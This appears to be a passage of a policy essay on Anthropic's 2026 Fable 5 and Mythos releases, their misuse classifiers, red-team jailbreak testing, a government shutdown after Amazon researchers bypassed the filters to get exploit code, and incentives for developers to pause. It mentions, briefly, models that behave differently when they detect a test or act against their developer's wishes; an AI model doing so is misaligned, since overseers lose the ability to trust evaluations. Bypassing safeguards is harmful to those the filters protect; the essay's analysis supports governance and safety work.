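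A better model doesn't necessarily speed up repairs. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't first need a volunteer to read a report.

### General release in June

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the best tools, far more than it could vet one at a time.

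In its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that general release would require safeguards it had "yet to develop". A week later, the company called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and began selling Fable 5.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had been trying to break them for weeks. The statement of 2 June may have been cautious because the tests were still running, or the company may have settled for less than it had originally wanted. It is difficult to tell because Anthropic never announced how well the safeguards had to perform.

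Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic launched the model a week after filing confidentially for its share offering, as The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* pointed out. In May the company had said its annualised revenue was over $47 billion.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 relies mainly on classifiers, smaller AI models that check each exchange for signs of misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this a much better experience than a refusal, since Opus can still help with most harmless questions.

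It's often impossible to tell a request's purpose from its wording. Somebody who asks a model to find flaws in a program may own the program or want to break into it. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block not only clearly dangerous requests but also some that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests, and a person who finds a small gap in them usually gets only material from the margin, which isn't very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

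Fable 5 has other defences in case the classifiers fail. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. The company also keeps every conversation for 30 days, because an attacker can divide a task into dozens of innocent-looking questions and the pattern may be visible only afterwards. It promised not to train models on this data, to record every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

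Testers in a programme that paid them for finding weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Another outside group tried harmful cyberattack requests with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But each attempt was a single request, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who adjusts the approach after every failure. Anthropic thinks some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

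### Blocked questions and stored data

Fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered the switch to Opus at launch. The rate varied widely between users because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. A tax adviser might never notice the filters, but a biologist would trigger them constantly, and people asking for help with a lab result or a school assignment could also get the weaker model.

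Anthropic loosened the biology filters on 7 August, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, and Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

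Broad filters can cost a developer far less than a delay. In the earlier invented example, a two-month delay costs $1.8 billion. If the developer instead launches immediately with broad filters that reduce its margin by 5% for those two months, it loses $90 million. The real difference is probably smaller, because a drug company that can't use the model for biology may not buy it. But even if the filters drove away a quarter of the business, the developer would lose $450 million, still much less than it would lose from the delay.

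Customers objected to Anthropic storing their data as well as to the blocked requests. Anthropic admitted that many users found the filters too broad and that the 30-day rule "carries real costs for us with customers". A reviewer at ServeTheHome, a site about computer servers, was careful about what to give Fable 5 because Anthropic was storing the history.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce both problems. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests, according to TechSpot. The company is also preparing a system that monitors conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so that customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping any data can still use the models.

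### The same model with fewer filters

Fable 5's cybersecurity filters block many of the people with the best reasons to use its hacking abilities. A bank's security team has to attack the bank's own systems to test whether they are secure, and its requests look much like a criminal's. Anthropic therefore sells the same model without these filters, under the name Mythos 5, to organisations it has vetted. Vetting an organisation is often easier than working out what its requests are for.

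Each group of vetted users gets only some of the restricted abilities. At launch, Glasswing partners could upgrade from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 for security work. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on, so that they wouldn't also get its hacking abilities.

Vetting takes time and can fail. Someone who steals a vetted user's login gets the model without the filters, and contractors had already used Mythos Preview without permission for about two weeks. In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation-only programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2.

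### The export order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed nationality checks.

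The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass added very little risk. The government may still have worried that someone who could get past the filters in one place would eventually do so in another.

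The original warning came from Amazon, which had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon had little to gain from a shutdown. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model later that month, so its concern wasn't only with Anthropic. These facts weigh against a political motive, which some people might suspect because of an earlier dispute. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

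Two weeks of negotiation followed, with other executives leading Anthropic's side. Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that Amodei kept a low profile, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction. On 30 June the government lifted the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

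Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to new frontier models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also agreed to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

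Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity in the draft depends on how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how hard it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. All four companies sell AI models and would benefit from a lenient scale, so a government would have good reason to set its own threshold for intervening.

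Anthropic also had a financial reason to settle. Bove notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that investors might have been reluctant to buy shares in a company whose models the government could switch off at will.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic hasn't published its losses from the 19-day shutdown, but a rough ceiling on the direct loss is about $400 million, or 2.4% of third-quarter revenue. This estimate assumes that Fable 5's 11.4% share of business spending in August held for all customers, which would mean the model was earning about $650 million of Anthropic's $5.7 billion in monthly revenue.

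The true figure was probably lower, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and many customers could go back to Opus 4.8. The ServeTheHome reviewer lost a promising programming project that older models handled much less accurately, but few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly. The estimate doesn't include customers who later chose another supplier because they no longer trusted Anthropic to keep its models running. The company warned in its prospectus that similar orders could cause "significant reputational harm", Business Standard reported.

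FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, expected the order to hurt Anthropic mainly by making bad outcomes more likely. It put the company's pessimistic valuation at about $627 billion during the shutdown and about $720 billion after it ended, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It also moved its median date for the share offering from December back to November, the month Anthropic sold its shares. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to launch its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions.

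### OpenAI's delays

OpenAI also reportedly planned in April to limit a cybersecurity product to selected users. On 26 June, the day the government partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 would go first to partners the government had approved and become more widely available in the following weeks. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI did this at the administration's request, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. The delay therefore shows little about how long OpenAI would have waited by choice.

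Astra is a better comparison. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by the middle of October, so the delay was probably no more than about ten weeks, compared with nine for Anthropic. Anthropic's current comparison of hacking scores lists GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI now also has a separate version for security work.

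### Why Anthropic waited

Anthropic says it waited for safety reasons. This explains its choice of first partners, who maintained software that many people depend on and could use the model only to defend it. It also explains why the company still restricted the hacking skills after 9 June, when it could have earned more by selling them to everyone.

Other people suspected that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve Mythos Preview widely, and chips were clearly scarce in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then planned to charge extra for it until it had more capacity. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it, and only for the first week. Mythos Preview's much higher price suggests that it was more expensive to run, which would have made a general release even harder in April. A chip shortage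 may have affected the date of the general release, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic vetted customers and restricted them to cybersecurity. A company that was only short of chips could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone who would pay $125 per million tokens.

Anthropic benefited from the publicity, and Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". But the announcement alone would have brought most of that publicity, without the later filters that annoyed customers or the storage rule that made some of them wary.

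There is less evidence that Anthropic restricted access so it could charge a premium. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, but participants got the first $100 million of use free, and Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5. If Anthropic had wanted to profit from exclusivity, it would probably have charged vetted users more for Mythos 5, which had fewer limits, than it charged the public for Fable 5.

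OpenAI's similar delay over Astra is some further evidence for the safety explanation, because it involved the same kind of ability at a different company. But each company could see what the other was doing, and both were under pressure from the same government, so the two cases aren't independent.

### What nine weeks of restriction achieved

The general release of Fable 5 left only the risky abilities restricted. Ordinary customers could use the model for programming, finance and most other work, but criminals still couldn't get its hacking skills without breaking the filters. Defenders therefore had a head start of about seven months, from April until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Only the first two of those months came before the general release.

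The earlier formula for a head start gives a rough estimate of how much this helped open-source software. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them within about six weeks. If that pace continued, they would fix half in roughly seven months. A two-month head start would prevent 18% of the harm those flaws could cause, and a seven-month one would prevent half. On these assumptions, most of the benefit came after June and depended on Fable's filters.

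The real benefit was probably smaller for open-source projects, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the suspected flaws. It was probably larger for companies such as Mozilla, which could fix their own code and send the new version to users automatically. Anthropic's partners also learned how to handle thousands of reports before attackers had an equally good model.

Commercial pressure probably shortened the delay before the general release. Anthropic launched with crude biology filters rather than wait weeks or months for better ones, and said it wanted to get the model to users as quickly as possible. It was also preparing to sell shares and competing with OpenAI for the same customers.

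But the pressure affected the product's quality more than the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic accepted more wrongly blocked requests to launch earlier, and much of the burden fell on its customers. They still can't buy the unfiltered hacking skills that led to the delay. As of December 2026, Mythos 5.2 remains available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

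## Promises to hold back, and what could make them last

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview by choice, since even its own safety policy didn't require it to. The next developer in that position may face a rival that is ready to sell its own model. That developer will probably keep a promise to hold back only if it would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

### Why one company's promise is fragile

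Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a new model that they haven't finished testing. Each can hold its model back until the tests are complete or release it now. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two AI companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to release a model or hold it back, and a higher number means a better outcome. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*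 (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. A promise by A to hold back changes these payoffs only if A would lose something by breaking it.

Now suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any developer that releases a model before testing is complete. A developer that releases alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If both release, each gets 0, and either could get 1 by holding back instead. Each developer now does better by holding back whatever the other does, so both hold back and get 3. Any penalty above 1 has this effect if the regulator catches every early release. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be above 2.

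The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A holds back, B releases, and A gets 1, worse than the 2 it would get with no rule. This is the usual objection to American rules that don't bind Chinese companies.

Developers might hold back without a regulator if they play the game again with every new model. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and then releases every time after that. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding back every time is worth 3/(1 − w). Releasing now brings 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, which is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good when w is 1/2 or more.

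This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. Releases are public, but a company can train a model or use it internally in secret. The arrangement also fails if a developer thinks the next model could decide the race, because later rounds would then matter little. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

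The payoff of 4 for releasing alone is also an assumption. If lawsuits, wary customers or the developer's conscience reduced it to 2.5, each developer would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Each would then need only credible assurance that the other would hold back, so a promise of the form "we will wait if you wait" could work.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy set safety levels and required stronger protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its protections could handle. One critic recalls employees comparing the policy to the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast as he sailed past the sirens. But from the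 beginning, Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay, observes that people remembered the promise to pause but paid less attention to this exception.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with looser descriptions. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"), and then to 1.7 a year later.

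Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, including that developers of sufficiently capable models should give a "strong argument" that the models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the older policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic now says it will "strive to advance" them, but doesn't commit to following them alone or unconditionally. It still commits to some protections regardless of what others do, and to publishing regular risk reports. It has also set itself safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding.

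Rivals' conduct now affects Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in several ways. TIME reported in February that the company had committed to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. With the top developers only weeks apart in late 2026, Anthropic's leaders could reasonably decide that it wasn't leading. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

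Anthropic can also argue that its model adds little risk because other developers' models already create most of it. If a risk report relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. The approval rule makes it harder for managers to use a rival's recklessness as an excuse, but they can still proceed if both bodies agree.

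Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would lead the field. Pausing alone corresponds to the row in the game where A holds back, B releases, and A gets 1. GovAI largely accepts this reasoning. It found that Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place, and thinks an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But many developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and GovAI warns that they may now drop their commitments too.

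*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* objects that Anthropic gave up the promise as soon as it conflicted with growth. The company raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. By June, the odds on a prediction market that Anthropic would ever pause under the policy had fallen from about a third to 2%. Both sides may be right. Keeping the existing protections costs Anthropic relatively little, but the old commitment would have required a pause only when the protections weren't good enough, which is when pausing would have cost the most.

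Six weeks after removing the commitment, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from general sale, which shows that a company can hold back without a written promise. But the old commitment covered training, and Anthropic restricted only the sale of Mythos while continuing to use it internally. The decision is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic would ever stop building its next model.

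The essay also argues that customers and investors reward only the restraint they can see. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February cost it a $200 million contract. Its valuation still more than doubled by the end of May, while investors seemed to ignore SaferAI's downgrades. Rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the rise, so this is weak evidence that investors reward principles, but it does suggest that a company can survive one public and expensive refusal. Customers would find it much harder to notice, and therefore to reward, a decision not to start a training run.

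### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve AI companies' policies included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies included both.

| Developer | When it holds a model back | How rivals' conduct can matter |
|---|---|---|
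| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Case by case, with a promised delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe | It can cite the risk from other models if the board and trust approve |
| OpenAI, 2025 policy | Until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with High capability | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards |
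| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | Until a company body accepts the safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level | It may adopt some protections only if other developers do |

OpenAI's release rule is the firmest of the three, though the company itself judges when a risk is small enough. Its policy defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat and requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell the model. The rule may have contributed to Astra's delay in August 2026.

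OpenAI also put conditions on its exception for rivals. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These steps make it harder for OpenAI to loosen its rules quietly. But the Beijing developer Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. That release looks like the kind of event the exception was written for, and it could give OpenAI grounds to loosen its rules.

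Google DeepMind's policy is closer to Anthropic's new approach. It treats some protections as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they would do little for society if only one developer adopted them. It is sensible for a developer not to spend money on a useless precaution, but if every developer reasons this way, each will wait for the others and none will adopt the protections.

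### What changes when the company has shareholders

Anthropic sold its first shares to the public in November 2026. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to focus on shareholders' wealth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In July, a Delaware court confirmed this difference in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites the case as legal protection for directors who put the public interest first.

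The law allows but doesn't require Anthropic's directors to delay a profitable model. They could decide that selling it does more good than waiting, since customers may use it to cure diseases or fix software. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly.

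Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep the board committed to the company's purpose. It has places for five trustees, who choose their own successors and can't profit from their voting share. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders control that election through a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the appointment and any removal. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could therefore be sure of only three seats, not the majority that Anthropic says it elects, and the seventh director might cast the deciding vote.

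The trustees can't order the company to delay a model. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz believes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist.

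The founders' votes protect a decision to wait from impatient investors, but they also protect a decision to release. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. The arrangement also depends on seven people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders.

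Investors and suppliers can still pressure Anthropic without votes. Employees own shares, and a low share price makes it harder to raise money or recruit. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, lists seven companies that bought $26 billion of nonvoting shares alongside the public offering, and five of them sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. The suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't. AMD, for example, agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and half of that still depends on future milestones. If Anthropic slowed down and bought fewer chips, it might receive the money later or not at all. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

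Anthropic told investors that safety could cost them money. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the founders recalled withholding their most capable model until its safeguards were ready, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The company also says it may delay, restrict or withhold future models after assessing their risks. This makes it harder for a shareholder to complain that a delay came as a surprise. But Anthropic does not say how much revenue it is prepared to lose, and it admits elsewhere in the filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports.

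### Who can enforce the promises

| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors balance profit and public benefit | Under Delaware law, shareholders with 2% of a listed company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less | Courts defer to informed directors who have no personal conflict |
| The trust keeps its powers over the board | The trustees, the company, the founders' group, and outside investors with 10% of the relevant votes for a year | Few outside investors will qualify |
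| The company follows its published safety policy | California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Fines of at most $1 million per violation, and the company can rewrite the policy |
| The company tells investors the truth | Shareholders and the US securities regulator | Covers misleading statements, not dangerous releases |

Many investment funds could sue over the directors' duty to balance, because doing so requires $2 million of Anthropic shares, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November. They would probably lose unless the directors had failed to consider the balance or had a personal interest in the decision. Someone harmed by a model who owned no shares couldn't sue under this duty, but could still bring an ordinary lawsuit for damages.

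The 10% threshold for enforcing the trust agreement is much higher. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares have no general vote and so presumably don't count toward it. Sharma points out that an investor would also have to keep the 10% throughout the lawsuit. Unless somebody buys a stake that large, enforcement will depend on the people who already run the company and the trust.

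California's SB 53 gives an outsider some power over developers' safety policies, because it requires large developers to comply with the policies they publish. But a $1 million fine is small compared with the $1 billion a model could earn in its first month. A developer can also change its policy first, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law therefore discourages companies from secretly breaking their promises more than from withdrawing them.

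### Mandatory testing before release

A law that requires every developer to test its models is the closest real equivalent of the penalty in the game. It mainly reduces the rivals' advantage, because they can't sell untested models while the first developer waits.

Requiring rivals to wait too would also reduce the revenue a developer loses by delaying. In the invented example from earlier, a two-month delay costs $1.8 billion if rivals keep advancing on a fixed schedule, and about $130 million if the decline in profit starts only at launch. If every rival also had to wait two months, the cost would be closer to the lower figure. It would still be above that figure because computing would keep getting cheaper and developers outside the rule would keep catching up.

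Amodei has asked for mandatory tests, but US policy in 2026 was inconsistent. An executive order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting" for AI models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The same administration then took Fable 5 offline and, as Fortune (2026) reported, forced OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. Developers therefore faced government control over releases without a published standard to meet. They can't plan for an order that arrives three days after launch the way they could for a 60-day test.

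A testing law needs a standard that a model can fail, or it only adds a waiting period. It also has to deal with foreign developers that publish their weights. A government can stop companies in its own country from hosting an untested model, which reduces what the foreign developer earns, but it can't recall weights that are already public. A test tied to release also doesn't address theft or internal use before the release. A longer wait might increase those risks if the developer doesn't secure the model before testing begins.

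### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts can check whether a developer is keeping its promises, including promises about models that only the developer can use. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

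Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's safety system. He points to corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the trouble long before outsiders. Anthropic has told investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring misses some uses, and that it may have less visibility into its own processes as Claude writes more of its code. Someone who works inside the company for months is more likely to notice such problems than a tester who gets the finished model for two weeks.

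Embedded evaluators can let one developer know that another is really holding back, which indirectly eases the fear of losing ground to rivals. They can also report weak security, though each extra person with access is another way the weights could leak. They don't replace lost revenue. Their main weakness is that both companies invited them voluntarily and could dismiss them after a bad report. Bank examiners are protected from this, and a law would have to give AI evaluators the same protection before rivals could rely on them for long.

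### Liability and shared security costs

Liability makes a developer pay for more of the harm its model does to others, so selling early becomes less attractive. In the earlier example, a developer that bears 15% of the harm sells at once, because waiting two months would cost it $1.8 billion and save it only $1.5 billion. If new liability rules raised its share to 20%, waiting would save it $2 billion, so it would wait.

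The effect of liability on rivals depends on whether courts can reach them. An American competitor would face the same lawsuits, but a foreign developer with no American assets might not. Victims may also struggle to prove which model an attacker used. A company and its insurers might be unable to pay for the worst disasters, so compulsory insurance would help mainly with smaller ones.

Liability could also give developers a commercial reason to protect the weights better. In the earlier example of state-proof security, SL5 cost the developer $5.5 billion and reduced expected losses by $22 billion, but only $2 billion of that reduction was in the developer's own losses. If the developer were liable for a fifth of other people's losses from a theft, SL5 would save it another $4 billion, bringing its total savings to $6 billion, more than the cost. But a court might hesitate to blame a company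 for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service, so the law would need to specify the level of security expected of developers.

Sharing the costs deals with weak security more directly. Most of the $22 billion benefit goes to people outside the company, so taxpayers have a reason to contribute. Developers could also share the cost of designing safer chips, vetting staff and testing defences. If a secure chip design cost $2 billion, four companies could pay $500 million each instead of each paying for its own, though one flaw in the shared design could then expose all four. Sharing costs does little about lost revenue or a rival's launch, but it removes one reason to skimp on security, because no developer would fall behind by paying for it alone.

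### Pacing together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,134 signatures at the start (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

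The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. They worried that companies would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The Decoder highlighted their point that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

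A joint limit could ease all three parts of the problem. Developers would lose less revenue because their rivals would be waiting too, and none would gain an advantage by going first. They would also have more time to build secure data centres, which could matter a great deal if SL5 isn't available before 2028. A joint limit does more than any of the other supports, but it is also the hardest to arrange.

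The companies gave up almost nothing by signing the letter, so it is weak evidence that they would accept a real limit. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if others don't, but will slow down only if the industry does. OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits, which fits the same reasoning. Such limits would also have to bind Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Otherwise the companies that complied would be in the position of A when only A faces the penalty.

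In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately rather than wait for an international agreement (New York State Assembly, 2026). They described coordinated efforts as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. However, competitors that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. Congress or the antitrust authorities could protect a narrow agreement about testing periods, but a broad one could also help leading developers keep prices high and newcomers out.

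The parties would also need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors could monitor large groups of chips, since frontier training requires so many. But they would have to learn enough to recognise a secret training run without leaking the methods behind it. A limit on releases would be easier to check than a limit on training, though it would still let companies compete to build more capable models in private.

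### What a developer can do now

A developer that keeps its weights private can't create most of these supports alone. But it can decide how to handle a delay before anybody knows how much money is at stake. Sharma recommends that a company specify who can pause a launch, what evidence triggers the pause, and who can override it, with the reasons for an override written down before the model is released. Anthropic could also let its board's safety committee block a launch, although this would add a check only if the committee's members were willing to oppose the chief executive.

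Sharma also suggests that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. For the hypothetical model whose margin halves every six months, the delay would cost $2.5 billion, or 29% of what the model would ever earn. A company can make a delay easier by not promising customers a particular model by a particular date and not tying bonuses to launches.

A developer often gives up the least by holding back only the dangerous ability, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This works if the danger comes from what customers might ask for, but filters on their requests don't protect the company's own systems from a model that might act against its developer's wishes. In that case, the developer also has to restrict internal use, which slows its research and may let rivals pass it.

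A developer that is withholding a model can keep its weights at a few well-protected sites and add more sites only when it is ready to serve customers. The model has few users before then, so the developer has little need for them.

A developer could also offer its competitors specific terms for coordination. It could announce that it will wait 60 days after finishing its next model before releasing it, and allow independent tests during that time, if named competitors do the same. METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, so it could tell each company whether the other was keeping its word. Both companies would have to permit this, and the antitrust authorities would have to allow the arrangement.
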